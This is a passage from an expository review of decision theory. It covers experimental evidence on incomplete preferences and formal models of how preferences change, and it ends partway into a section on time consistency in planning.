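Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people directly. For each of 50 pairs of gambles, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same" or answer "I don't know". The payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. They recruited over 1,300 subjects online, 639 of them for the main sample.

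To give subjects a reason to answer carefully, the experimenters estimated each subject's preferences from the pairs she had ranked, predicted which of two other gambles she would want, and paid her accordingly. Pairs marked "I don't know" did not enter the estimate, so a subject could skip a question if her answer might mislead the experimenters. This incentive is weak because subjects learned little about how the estimation worked. Two very different estimation methods produced similar answers, which is reassuring but may mean that people treated the task as an ordinary survey.

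In the main sample, 39 per cent of subjects reported at least one gap, but gaps made up only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Subjects who reported any gaps averaged 3.3 in 50 comparisons. Subjects seem to have understood the difference between a tie and "I don't know". When a gamble appeared opposite itself, 93 per cent called it a tie and fewer than 1 per cent answered "I don't know".

In another treatment, the experimenters hid some of the payoffs or wrote them as convoluted formulas, and 76 per cent of subjects reported a gap at least once. This shows that people will report a gap when they have reason to. But the figure is a poor estimate of how common gaps are in their tastes, because someone who does not know what a gamble pays may rank it easily once she finds out.

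Nielsen and Rigotti also had the main subjects choose from the same pairs without the neutral answers. Ninety-five per cent reversed a strict preference at least once, which the experimenters interpret as a sign of gaps that people don't know they have. But each subject had expressed about 45 strict preferences, and only 14 per cent of these reversed. At that rate, if reversals were independent, nearly everyone would reverse at least once. Random errors in 7.6 per cent of answers would produce a 14 per cent reversal rate. Errors on that scale are plausible, because subjects failed 11 per cent of the time to rank one gamble above another when it paid more whatever the word was.

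The pattern of reversals is more informative, because more people reversed on the pairs where more people reported a gap, with correlations of about 0.8. A constant error rate would not produce these correlations, but they could arise if people make more errors when two gambles are close in value.

### Vague tastes or vague beliefs

To find out whether the gaps came from tastes or beliefs, Nielsen and Rigotti asked each subject how likely a verb was and whether she was certain of her answer. Of the 47 per cent who were uncertain, 43 per cent reported a gap in their preferences, compared with 36 per cent of those who were certain. Among the uncertain subjects, those who gave wider probability ranges were no more likely to report gaps.

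The experimenters then told about 300 new subjects the exact probability, which was one third for some and one half for the rest. Thirty-seven per cent still reported a gap, compared with 39 per cent of the earlier subjects. Vague beliefs therefore cannot be the main source of these gaps, and vague tastes for risk are the natural alternative. Vague beliefs may play a small part, because among people who thought a verb was about as likely as not, "I don't know" made up 3 per cent of answers from those who were unsure of the odds and 2 per cent from those who knew them.

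### Paying to put off a choice

Costa-Gomes and colleagues offered subjects five headsets of similar price, in all 26 possible menus of two or more. Some subjects had to choose every time. Others could answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost them £1 in one experiment and 50 pence in another if that menu later counted for payment. Of the 154 subjects with this option, 35 per cent used it, and they did so for about 12 menus on average.

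Among people who could defer, 71 per cent never violated the weak axiom in the choices they made, compared with 57 per cent of those who could not. The difference may arise because forcing people to choose across gaps in their preferences makes them look irrational, an explanation that Bouacida also explores for experiments that allow only one choice per menu. It may also arise because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues allow for this by calculating predictive success, and most of the difference disappears, with scores of 0.61 for people who could defer and 0.57 for those who could not.

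A personality questionnaire provides better evidence. Among subjects who had to choose every time, 70 per cent of the most decisive third were consistent, compared with 47 per cent of the most indecisive third. Both groups faced the same menus and made the same number of choices.

People may also defer for reasons unrelated to gaps. In the first experiment, subjects could try out the headsets before making their final choice, so some may have paid to learn more about them. But about as many deferred in the second experiment, where they could not try them out. In the first experiment, 58 subjects deferred even when the menu contained only one headset, which is harder to explain because they had nothing to compare and could only lose money by waiting. Costa-Gomes and colleagues exclude these subjects and report that the main results also hold when they are included. Without such menus, however,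 an experimenter would have counted these subjects' other deferrals as gaps.

### Choosing several options at once

In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (Gerasimou, 2021), 282 subjects saw 50 menus of gift-card pairs and could select as many options as they liked from each. Some could also defer the choice at a small cost. If a subject had selected everything on the menu that determined her reward, she received one of the options at random. If she had selected only some, she could pick one of those at the end at no cost.

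Multiple selections make the test of Eliaz and Ok easier to apply. Suppose a subject selects both A and B when they are the only options, but only B and C when C is also available. If she selects every option that no other option beats, then C beats A but not B. C would beat both if she were indifferent between A and B, so she has a gap between them. In another model, she selects her best options if there are any and defers otherwise, so selecting both A and B indicates indifference and deferring indicates a gap.

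Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, reports that about 55 per cent of subjects fit one of the models well. Ordinary utility maximisation fits 33 per cent best, and a model with gaps fits 22 per cent best. In the earlier analysis, nearly two thirds of those best fit by the model with gaps had both ties and gaps that the method could tell apart, and a further 10 per cent of all subjects seemed to be taking anything good enough or deliberately randomising. None of these accounts explains the behaviour of the remaining third or so.

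The incentives are strict only when a subject selects the whole menu. A subject who ranks A above B and B above C loses nothing by selecting both A and B, since she can still take A at the end. So some apparent ties may reflect a wish to keep a second option open.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl asked subjects 21 questions, in each of which they could win €15 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. The first urn held 100 red and black balls in a known mixture, which changed by five balls from one question to the next. The second always held the same unknown mixture. Subjects could also let a random device pick the urn. If a subject assigns a single probability to winning with the second urn, she should be indifferent at most once. If she thinks her chance is somewhere between 33 and 47 per cent, she may be unable to rank the urns when the first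 offers a 35, 40 or 45 per cent chance.

Of the 35 subjects in the main analysis, 48 per cent used the random device more than once. The experimenters then raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20 for a new group. If money has constant marginal utility, the range from 33 to 47 per cent now corresponds to a range from 44 to 63 per cent for a €15 prize, so repeated randomising should move to questions with higher known odds, and it did.

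However, some people may randomise because they like to. In the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl ran a further experiment to test this. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, they checked whether subjects would pay a small amount to randomise. About half of the repeated randomisers never would, which fits Bewley's model of gaps due to uncertain beliefs. About a third always would, which fits a liking for randomisation. About half of all subjects had randomised repeatedly, so only about a quarter of all subjects clearly behaved as if they had gaps.

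Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) ran a stronger test in *Difficult Decisions*. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. They could bet on either shape or set the odds for a random draw between the two bets. They also valued each bet separately by stating what known chance of winning the prize would be equally good, either as a single number or as a range. When a lottery's chance of winning fell within a student's range, the student received either the lottery or the bet, with equal probability.

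Suppose a subject gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both bets. The argument that her preferences have gaps goes as follows:

1. When she could have a 55 per cent lottery, she chooses a coin toss between that lottery and the bet on the left. She makes the same choice with the bet on the right.
2. If her preferences are complete, each coin toss must be at least as good as the lottery for her, since otherwise she would have taken the lottery.
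3. If she also likes mixing, or at least doesn't mind it, then an equal mixture of the two coin tosses must be at least as good as the lottery.
4. But exactly one of the two bets wins, so this mixture gives her a ½ × 50 + ½ × 55 = 52.5 per cent chance of the prize. That is worse than 55 per cent.

A liking for randomisation therefore cannot explain her answers. Subjects gave at least one range in 41 per cent of rounds, and in 43 per cent of those rounds their answers conflicted with every complete ranking of this general kind. Of the rounds where they randomised between the two shapes, 32 per cent fit indifference, 38 per cent fit a liking for randomisation and 30 per cent fit neither.

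The argument assumes that subjects consider each question separately. Some subjects were also not paying attention, as only 114 of the 218 gave sensible answers in all three of the easiest rounds. Counting only those 114 subjects and leaving out the easiest rounds reduces the 30 per cent to 26 per cent. Everyone presumably wants to win the money, so any gaps here must come from beliefs. Vague tastes may be the main source of gaps between simple gambles, but beliefs can cause gaps too.

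### Other explanations

The share of people who appear to have gaps depends heavily on the method. In the studies that Nielsen and Rigotti review, it ranges from about 10 per cent, when answering "I do not know" meant that the experimenter chose, to 87 per cent, when subjects marked the questions they felt unsure about. In the second case, payment depended only on where subjects switched from one option to the other, so they had no financial reason to report their uncertainty accurately.

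*Indistinguishable options* are one possible explanation. Cettolin and Riedl tested it by replacing the unknown urn with a sure €7.50. Subjects still faced some nearly equal options, but only 10 per cent randomised more than once, which also makes simple error an unlikely explanation for the original 48 per cent. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people reported gaps between gambles with very different payoffs and ties between more similar ones. Halevy and colleagues compared a pair of squares with a pair of rectangles of almost the same areas:

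| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Average frequency of betting on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Valued both bets at exactly 50 per cent | 50% | 18% |
| Gave a range for at least one bet | 32% | 54% |
| Median response time | 39 seconds | 48 seconds |

Subjects were about equally good at finding the larger shape whether the shapes were squares or rectangles. But squares differ only in side length, while comparing rectangles requires weighing height against width. Subjects mostly treated the squares as a tie and were more likely to give a range for the rectangles, so difficulty in seeing which shape is larger cannot fully explain the difference.

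*Saving effort* could explain why people skip or defer, but they usually took longer when they appeared to have a gap. "I don't know" answers took 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.8 for strict preferences, though this difference could be due to chance. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people were no more likely to defer on larger menus, which might overwhelm them, or later in the session, when they might be tired.

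*Random taste* is harder to exclude because it can produce both reversals and the pattern that, in the sweetening test, counts as evidence of a gap. It does not explain why people answer "I don't know" or give a range, because someone whose taste varies still has a definite preference at any given moment. Halevy and colleagues put all the questions for a round on one screen, so their result doesn't depend on comparing answers from different occasions.

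People may also form preferences during an experiment. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that, among subjects who had to choose every time, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 per cent with each new menu. Some early inconsistencies may therefore reflect gaps in subjects' preferences that they closed by thinking about the headsets.

*A liking for randomisation* can affect answers even in experiments that offer no coin toss. Halevy and colleagues point out that a subject who would rather mix two gambles than take either one cannot say so in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, and might answer "I don't know" instead. Charging for randomisation and comparing subjects' answers across questions both help to identify such people.

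### Designing an elicitation

An experimenter who only wants to know how people rank simple gambles can usually force a choice. If about 3 per cent of comparisons involve a gap, 50 questions will produce one or two arbitrary answers per person. Forcing a choice is riskier when the options differ in several respects, as jobs and medical treatments do.

In such cases, experiments can usefully offer "equally good" and "I can't rank these" as separate answers. A few pairs of identical options will show whether participants understand "equally good", and a few pairs in which one option is plainly better will show how often they make mistakes. If participants can defer, some menus should contain only one option.

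When a participant gives either neutral answer, the experimenter can improve each option in turn, by several amounts, and mix these questions in with others. If an extra 50 pence makes her prefer whichever option it is added to, a tie is the simplest explanation. If neither 50 pence nor £2 does, a gap is more likely, provided that she can see the difference and that the pattern occurs more often than her error rate would predict. Repeating the questions on another day would show how stable her answers are, but the experimenter could not tell a gap from a changing taste unless the participant also reported a range, or an inability to rank the options, on a single occasion. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes ways to reward people for revealing how incomplete their beliefs and tastes are.

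If someone gives a range, the experimenter should record the range, not a single point of indifference within it. A policymaker may still need a single number, for example to decide who is worst off. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, argue that any method of reducing such ranges to a complete ranking involves a value judgement. Choosing the midpoint rather than the lower end, for instance, is a value judgement that can change who is identified as worst off.

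## Writing down a change of preference

On Monday someone chooses an Afghan restaurant over a Chinese one, and on Tuesday she chooses the Chinese one. It is tempting to record a change of preference, but there are at least five possible explanations:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| New information | On Tuesday she reads that the Afghan restaurant's cook has left | On Monday she says that she would switch if the cook left |
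| A different context | On Tuesday she is with a friend who dislikes Afghan food | She goes back to the Afghan restaurant when the friend is away |
| The passing of time | On Monday she was booking for the following week, and on Tuesday she wants to eat at once | She chooses the Afghan restaurant again when she next books a week ahead |
| A gap settled differently | She has no ranking of the two restaurants | On both days, a small discount at either restaurant fails to settle her choice |
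| A change of basic taste | She has grown tired of Afghan food | She still chooses the Chinese restaurant when her information, company and delay are the same as on Monday |

News can cause a change of preference without justifying it. Strohmaier and Messerli compare two cases in *Preference Change* (2023). In the first, someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets learns which one will win, and now prefers it. Her old preference for winning, together with her new belief, justifies the new preference. In the second, an outgoing person loses all interest in parties after a letter tells him that someone he loved has died. The letter caused the change, but it told him nothing about parties that would justify it. They call a preference fundamental if the agent's other preferences and beliefs neither justify nor determine it, and they count only the second case as a change in a fundamental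 preference.

Evidence about the agent's body and history can also help distinguish a change of taste from a change of context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that eating varies with blood sugar and sexual behaviour with hormones, and that most people remember their own tastes changing since childhood. But the distinction depends partly on how finely the modeller describes outcomes. If hunger is part of the outcome, a change in hunger changes which outcomes are available but not how the agent ranks them.

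Choices alone cannot distinguish between the five explanations. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a separate ranking at every moment and has no axiom connecting one moment with another, so a reversal over time is consistent with all its axioms. An agent performs one action at a time, which shows only that she ranks its goal above the goals of the other available actions. The modeller can therefore put that goal at the top of that moment's ranking and arrange the rest in any order.

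Suppose she chooses from the same three restaurants on five evenings. If she keeps one strict ranking, she must choose the same restaurant every time, so only 3 of the 243 conceivable sequences of choices are possible. If she may have a new ranking every evening, all 243 are possible. A useful model of preference change therefore has to hold something fixed.

### New beliefs about the same worlds

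The most conservative approach lets only beliefs change. Jeffrey (1977), in *A note on the kinematics of preference*, used his formula for V(X), the probability-weighted average over the worlds where X is true, to model what happens when an agent becomes certain of a proposition A. Her new value for any proposition X that is compatible with A is

V_A(X) = V(A and X).

Suppose an agent is choosing between two holidays:

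| Holiday | Calm weather in Florida | Storm in Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Florida beach | 10 | 0 |
| Mountains elsewhere | 6 | 6 |

If the probability of a storm is 0.2 whichever holiday she takes, the beach is worth 8 and the mountains 6, so she prefers the beach. If she learns that a storm is coming, the beach is worth 0 and the mountains are still worth 6, so she prefers the mountains. But her ranking of the four combinations in the table hasn't changed.

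Here the holiday and the weather are probabilistically independent. The rule also covers beliefs about causes and effects. Someone may prefer fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities, and lose the preference when she stops believing this.

Jeffrey's rule applies only when the agent becomes certain of something. The Encyclopedia notes that a preference may also change because something merely becomes more likely, and that a more general rule for updating probabilities covers such cases. If a forecast raises the probability of a storm to 0.5, the beach is worth 5 and she prefers the mountains. She switches to the mountains once the probability exceeds 0.4.

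The rule also lets the modeller test whether new information explains a change of preference, by asking about V(A and X) before the agent learns A. Suppose the agent chooses the mountains over the beach when a storm warning arrives. If she had said beforehand that she would choose the mountains in a storm, the new information explains her choice. If she had said that she would still choose the beach, something else must have changed.

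The rule cannot describe every change of preference. Suppose a perfectly reliable forecast will arrive tomorrow, and the agent thinks it will predict calm weather with probability 0.8 and a storm with probability 0.2. The beach will then be better than the mountains by 4 if the forecast is for calm weather and worse by 6 if it is for a storm. Today the beach is better by the average of these, 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2, assuming that her choice of holiday does not affect the forecast. An average cannot be positive if every number in it is negative, so if she prefers the beach today, at least one possible forecast must leave her still preferring it. An agent who prefers beaches now but is sure that she will prefer mountains in ten years, whatever she learns about either, therefore expects a change that new information alone cannot explain.

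The rule also never changes the ranking of complete worlds. If the agent already knew everything about what a calm beach would be like but comes to find even that dull, Jeffrey's model cannot record the change.

### Stable tastes under changing circumstances

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that modellers should not need to record such changes. They proposed treating basic tastes as stable and the same for everyone, and explaining apparent changes by differences in prices, incomes and information. On this approach, people's basic tastes are for things they produce from the goods they buy.

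In their account of heroin addiction, the basic good is "euphoria", which people produce with heroin. Using heroin reduces a stock of "euphoria capital", so later doses produce less. Suppose someone wants 10 units of euphoria a week. At first a dose yields 5 units, so he takes two doses. Later a dose yields only 2 units, so he takes five. He uses more heroin, but his taste for euphoria has not changed.

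This works only if demand is inelastic, meaning that the amount of euphoria he wants falls by a smaller proportion than its price rises. Each unit of euphoria now takes two and a half times as much heroin as before. If he then wanted only 3 units, he would take one and a half doses, and the model would predict that addicts cut down.

Stigler and Becker explain fashion similarly. People who liked shoulder pads in the 1980s and later stopped wearing them wanted social distinction all along. A jacket provides it only while its style is new in the right way, so the same taste leads to different purchases as styles age.

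According to the Encyclopedia, economists largely stopped discussing preference change after this paper. But a model with stable tastes doesn't show that tastes are stable, because a modeller with enough freedom to invent basic goods and stocks could explain any sequence of choices. The account of addiction is testable if the modeller can measure tolerance separately, for example by the dose needed for a given effect. It is circular if the only evidence that euphoria capital has fallen is that the person uses more heroin.

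Stigler and Becker claimed that, compared with assuming stable tastes, "no other approach of comparable generality and power is available". Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a model in which tastes can change is at least as general, since constant tastes are a special case of it. The case for stable tastes must therefore rest on simplicity and on avoiding convenient assumptions. Richard Bradley has argued that the beliefs a modeller must attribute to people to keep their tastes constant may be just as convenient. Franz Dietrich and Christian List make the related point that describing options more finely until every change of preference looks like learning makes the model less psychologically plausible, because the agent then needs beliefs and preferences about far more things.

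Heroin is also an awkward example for Stigler and Becker. As Strohmaier and Messerli point out, it interferes with the nervous system, and if preferences are states of that system, it is easy to see how the drug could change them. This is a strong reason to allow changes of taste for anyone who regards preferences as mental states, though it will not persuade an economist who regards them as summaries of choices.

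Bradley goes further and doubts that any preference is immune to learning. Even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs about the circumstances. In *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), he treats preference change as a matter of judgement and making up one's mind, not as a calculation from fixed desires and new information. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that information can affect every preference, but still think that some are fundamental. If every preference depended on another for its justification, the chain would either go on forever, which a finite mind could not store, or return to its starting point, which would justify nothing.

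### Revising the ordering itself

If a basic taste has changed, the modeller needs a rule for adjusting the rest of the ordering. Sven Ove Hansson proposed one in 1995, adapting the AGM theory of belief change, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) explains it with three restaurants. An agent prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, so A ≻ B ≻ C. After sampling the menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She cannot simply replace A ≻ C with C ≻ A, because that would create the cycle C ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C.

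The revised ordering has to meet these requirements:

- **Success.** It contains the new preference.
- **Consistency.** It satisfies the axioms, such as transitivity.
- **Minimal change.** Among the orderings that meet the other two requirements, it is as similar as possible to the old one.

A simple way to measure similarity is to write each ordering as a list of weak preferences and count those that appear in one list but not the other:

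| New ordering | Weak preferences lost | Weak preferences gained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ≻ A ≻ B | A ≽ C, B ≽ C | C ≽ A, C ≽ B | 4 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | A ≽ C, A ≽ B | C ≽ A, B ≽ A | 4 |
| C ≻ A, with B unranked against both | A ≽ C, A ≽ B, B ≽ C | C ≽ A | 4 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | A ≽ C, A ≽ B, B ≽ C | C ≽ A, C ≽ B, B ≽ A | 6 |

The four other preorders in which C ≻ A each have a total of 5. Minimal change therefore rules out the complete reversal, but the new preference still does not determine the new ordering, because moving only C ties with moving only A. If the agent's preferences may have gaps, withdrawing B from the ranking ties with them too.

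Hansson solves this by having the input also specify which options are "loosened". The modeller first minimises changes among the other options and only then counts all changes. If the agent has developed a liking for Chinese food, C is loosened. The comparison between A and B then takes priority, and only C ≻ A ≻ B preserves it. If she has grown tired of Afghan food, A is loosened and the result is B ≻ C ≻ A. Loosening B does not help, because the only comparison that does not involve B, between A and C, is the one that has to change.

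An agent may also give up a preference without adopting its opposite, which Hansson calls contraction. If she no longer prefers A to C, she must also give up A ≻ B or B ≻ C, since together they imply A ≻ C. *Efficient minimal preference change* presents a fast algorithm for giving up one preference with the least possible loss, but proves that doing the same for a set of preferences is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Hansson's framework also has operations for adding and removing options.

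Grüne-Yanoff defends minimal change on the grounds that revising preferences takes effort, that old preferences preserve the results of reasoning the agent may have forgotten, and that long-term plans need stable preferences. These are good reasons to avoid needless changes, but weaker reasons to measure a change by how many comparisons it alters. If the agent now prefers Chinese to Afghan food because she has started to care about price, and Chinese is the cheapest and Afghan the most expensive, it makes sense for her whole ranking to reverse.

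### Ranking the comparisons

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, break the tie by ranking the agent's old comparisons. They start from a ranking without ties or gaps and revise it by a strict partial order, which may leave some options unranked. They call the comparisons between neighbours in the old ranking "direct" and assume the agent inferred the others by transitivity.

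Suppose the old ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D and the new information is C ≻ A. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Start with C ≻ A and add every old comparison that does not conflict with it. D stays below the other three.
2. Take the direct comparisons that are part of the conflict, A ≻ B and B ≻ C, in order of importance.
3. Add each one if the result has no cycle, and otherwise leave it out. Comparisons of equal importance stand or fall together.

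If A ≻ B is more important, the new ranking is C ≻ A ≻ B ≻ D. If B ≻ C is more important, the ranking is B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ D. If they are equally important, the agent loses both preferences and has gaps between A and B and between B and C.

Haret and Wallner also state postulates that do not mention the procedure. One requires the new ordering to consist of the new information, some of the old direct comparisons and whatever follows from them by transitivity. This is stricter than allowing anything that follows from the old and new preferences together. A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A form a cycle, so every comparison between these options follows by transitivity, including those in the complete reversal. Another postulate requires the agent to keep every comparison that is not part of a conflict. With some further postulates, they prove that an agent revises coherently exactly when she acts as if she had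 a ranking of her comparisons. An observer can therefore infer something about this ranking from how she revises. If she moves from A ≻ B ≻ C to C ≻ A ≻ B, the comparison between A and B mattered more to her than the one between B and C.

One drawback is that the procedure needs a starting point without gaps, but its result may have them. The modeller can be sure of being able to repeat it only if no two comparisons are equally important.

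### Spreading a change of taste

Bradley has a rule for working out how a change in one desire affects others. If the agent's beliefs stay the same and her values for mutually exclusive and exhaustive possibilities A₁, A₂, … change from V to V*, the new value of any proposition X is

V*(X) = V(X) + Σ [V*(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)] × P(Aᵢ given X).

Suppose the agent values the Florida beach at 5 and the mountains at 6. She then comes to enjoy swimming, which raises the value of a holiday with swimming by 4. If she would swim with probability 0.75 at the beach and 0.25 in the mountains, the value of the beach rises by 0.75 × 4 = 3, to 8, and that of the mountains by 0.25 × 4 = 1, to 7, so she now prefers the beach. The rule assumes that the change doesn't alter her preferences among holidays with swimming or among holidays without it.

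Hansson's model cannot do this, because it contains no probabilities. But Grüne-Yanoff objects that Bradley's rule does not help with the three restaurants. The restaurants are themselves the possibilities whose values have changed, so the formula just returns the numbers the modeller puts in. He considers adding a measure of similarity, such as the number of options whose value changes. But if A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 5, raising C to 11 and lowering A to 4 each change one value, so this measure leaves the same tie.

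Bradley also proved that his general rule can represent any change in probabilities and values, given a suitable choice of possibilities. The rule is therefore good for describing changes, but it can't exclude any change until the modeller says which possibilities changed.

### Changing which properties matter

Dietrich and List explain a change of preference by a change in the agent's reasons. Each option has certain properties, and at any time only some of them motivate the agent. A fixed "weighing relation" ranks sets of properties, and the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X's motivating properties rank at least as high as Y's.

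For a small example, let the weighing relation add up points:

| Restaurant | Properties | Cooking and quiet matter | Price and distance matter | All four matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan (A) | Excellent cooking (5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Bangladeshi (B) | Quiet (2), cheap (2) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese (C) | Cheap (2), close by (1) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If the agent cares about cooking and quiet, her ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C. If she later cares only about price and distance, it becomes C ≻ B ≻ A. She has learned nothing new about the restaurants, and the points have not changed. Minimal change rules out this complete reversal.

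With these points, the model rules out the ranking C ≻ A ≻ B. As long as cooking matters, A has 5 points and C has at most 3. Once cooking stops mattering, A has no points and cannot rank above B. So if she moves from A ≻ B ≻ C to C ≻ A ≻ B, the modeller has the wrong properties or the wrong points, or the points themselves have changed.

The fixed weighing relation is also the model's main limitation. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a student for whom a mathematical course always ranks below one with no motivating properties. In the model, she could never come to prefer physics to medicine for its mathematics, whichever properties mattered to her. But people sometimes come to love a subject they hated, and doing so is neither irrational nor contrary to any known law of psychology.

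Strohmaier and Messerli also argue that the model does not describe fundamental change. The weighing relation is a kind of preference, as Dietrich and List later accepted, and it determines the agent's preferences between restaurants. Both this model and Stigler and Becker's keep a deeper ranking fixed, but only Dietrich and List's lets the agent's motivation change while her beliefs and circumstances stay the same.

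### Whether an experience changes anything

Hansson's model begins after a preference has changed. Strohmaier and Messerli want to explain why an experience changes one person's preferences and not another's. Their example is two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who both prefer medicine to physics. After both see a patient die, Doyle comes to prefer physics, while Paris still prefers medicine. Both already knew that patients die, and they experienced the death in the same way.

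The proposed difference is commitment, which measures how resistant a preference is to change. This is separate from its strength. A fickle lover has a strong preference that may be gone in two days, while most people's preference for having $1,010 over $1,000 is weak but would take something like a religious conversion to reverse. An experience has a content, here that physics is better than medicine, and an intensity. The model has two rules:

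- If the agent's preferences change, she adopts the ordering that fits the experience and has the lowest total commitment to the preferences she gives up.
- They change only if the intensity of the experience is greater than that total.

If the patient's death has an intensity of 7, Doyle's commitment to preferring medicine is 6 and Paris's is 8, then only Doyle changes.

In the restaurant example, suppose the agent's commitments are 2 to A ≻ C, 3 to A ≻ B and 1 to B ≻ C. To accept C ≻ A, she could move C to the top, which overrides commitments totalling 2 + 1 = 3, move A to the bottom, which overrides 2 + 3 = 5, or reverse the whole ranking, which overrides all 6. She will therefore adopt C ≻ A ≻ B if a meal has an intensity above 3. A meal with an intensity of 2.5 exceeds her commitment to A ≻ C, but it leaves her ranking unchanged because she would also have to give up B ≻ C.

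The difficulty is measuring commitments and experiences on a common scale, which the model needs in order to add commitments and compare them with an experience. Comparing Doyle with Paris also requires the scale to be the same for both. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest using how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is as a rough measure of its intensity, and acknowledge that measuring intensity independently of preference change will be hard. Without such a measure, any outcome could be made to fit the model by claiming that the experience was or wasn't intense enough. If commitments stayed fixed, the model would still predict that someone who resists an experience would also resist a milder one with the same content.

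### What each model leaves out

| Model | What changes | What stays fixed | What it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey | Probabilities | The ranking of complete worlds | A new preference between two complete worlds |
| Stigler and Becker | Prices, incomes, stocks and information | Everyone's basic tastes | Different wants in identical circumstances |
| Hansson | Comparisons between options | As many other comparisons as possible | C ≻ B ≻ A from A ≻ B ≻ C and the single input C ≻ A |
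| Dietrich and List | Which properties motivate the agent | The weighing of properties | A preference between options with the same properties |
| Strohmaier and Messerli | Comparisons, after an intense enough experience | Commitments, until a preference changes | The opening or closing of a gap |

*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes a smoker who also wants a healthy life without nagging from her friends. She knows she can't have both, decides that health and peace matter more, and stops smoking, although she still craves cigarettes. After some months, the craving turns into aversion.

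She may have learned nothing new at either stage, in which case Jeffrey's model produces neither change. Dietrich and List can explain the first by saying that health and peace began to motivate her, and the second by saying that the pleasure of smoking stopped motivating her and the smell started to. Stigler and Becker could say that her habit wore off, but they would need evidence of this other than her no longer wanting to smoke. Hansson's model can record both changes but, as Cadilhac and colleagues point out, it leaves out beliefs, so it cannot record that she first stopped because of what she thought smoking would do to her life.

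No model can capture the second change if its only options are smoking and not smoking, because the agent prefers not smoking both before and after the change. To detect it, the modeller would have to ask whether she would like a harmless cigarette that her friends would never find out about. She would say yes in the first months and no later on.

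## Planning when one's own preferences will change

Some changes of preference are easy to predict. Suppose an agent values v apples arriving in D days at v/(1 + 2D). She prefers one apple today, worth 1, to two tomorrow, worth 0.67. But she prefers two apples in 51 days (0.0194) to one in 50 days (0.0099). If she keeps using the same formula, she will change her mind after 50 days, when the choice is between one apple today and two tomorrow.

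This cannot happen if she discounts exponentially, valuing v apples in D days at v × kᴰ for some constant k. Two apples on day D + 1 are then worth 2k times as much as one apple on day D, whatever D is. She therefore always prefers to wait if k is above 0.5, and never does if k is below 0.5.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that exponential discounting is the only way of discounting by distance in time that guarantees that later plans agree with earlier ones. The relative weight of two dates has to stay the same as both approach, so every extra day of delay must reduce a reward's value by the same proportion. The apple formula breaks this rule, because a day's delay removes two thirds of the value of an apple due today but only 2 per cent of the value of one due in 50 days.

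### Consistent plans without constant preferences

Dynamic consistency requires an agent who ranks a plan best now to still rank it best when the time comes to carry it out. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, states it as an axiom about plans that begin with the same consumption today. If the agent will consider the rest of plan f at least as good as the rest of plan g in every state that could occur tomorrow, then she considers f at least as good as g today.

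The axiom does not require her preferences to stay the same, and in Haskell's model they depend on what has happened to her. Suppose a runner can train or rest this month, and then enter a race or go to the beach:

| | Race | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 8 | 5 |
| After resting | 2 | 6 |

She will prefer the race if she has trained and the beach if she has rested. But she already agrees with both later preferences, so she can plan to train and race without expecting to change the plan.

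History-dependent preferences can make planning laborious, because the number of possible histories doubles with each day of training or resting. Haskell shows how to merge histories that make no difference to the agent's preferences. Two histories can be merged if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and both conditions still hold after any further step. If only the number of training days matters to the runner, 31 groups are enough for a 30-day month.

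Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- **Stationarity.** Delaying two rewards by the same amount does not change how the agent ranks them today.
- **Time invariance.** Moving both the rewards and the day of the decision by the same amount does not change the ranking.
- **Time consistency.** The ranking of two rewards with fixed dates does not change as those dates approach.

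Any two of time invariance, stationarity and time consistency imply the third. The apple formula satisfies time invariance but not stationarity, so it must violate time consistency. Preferences can be time consistent without being stationary. Strotz gives the example of looking forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. Someone might always prefer one glass on that date to two the next day, yet always prefer two glasses on 27 October to one on 26 October. These preferences violate stationarity, but she never disagrees with her earlier plans. Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

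In Halevy's experiments, at least half of the subjects were time consistent, but only three quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the time-inconsistent subjects made stationary choices. Present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards, violates stationarity, so it cannot explain why these subjects were inconsistent. Their preferences must have depended on the date of the decision in some other way.

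### Four ways to plan

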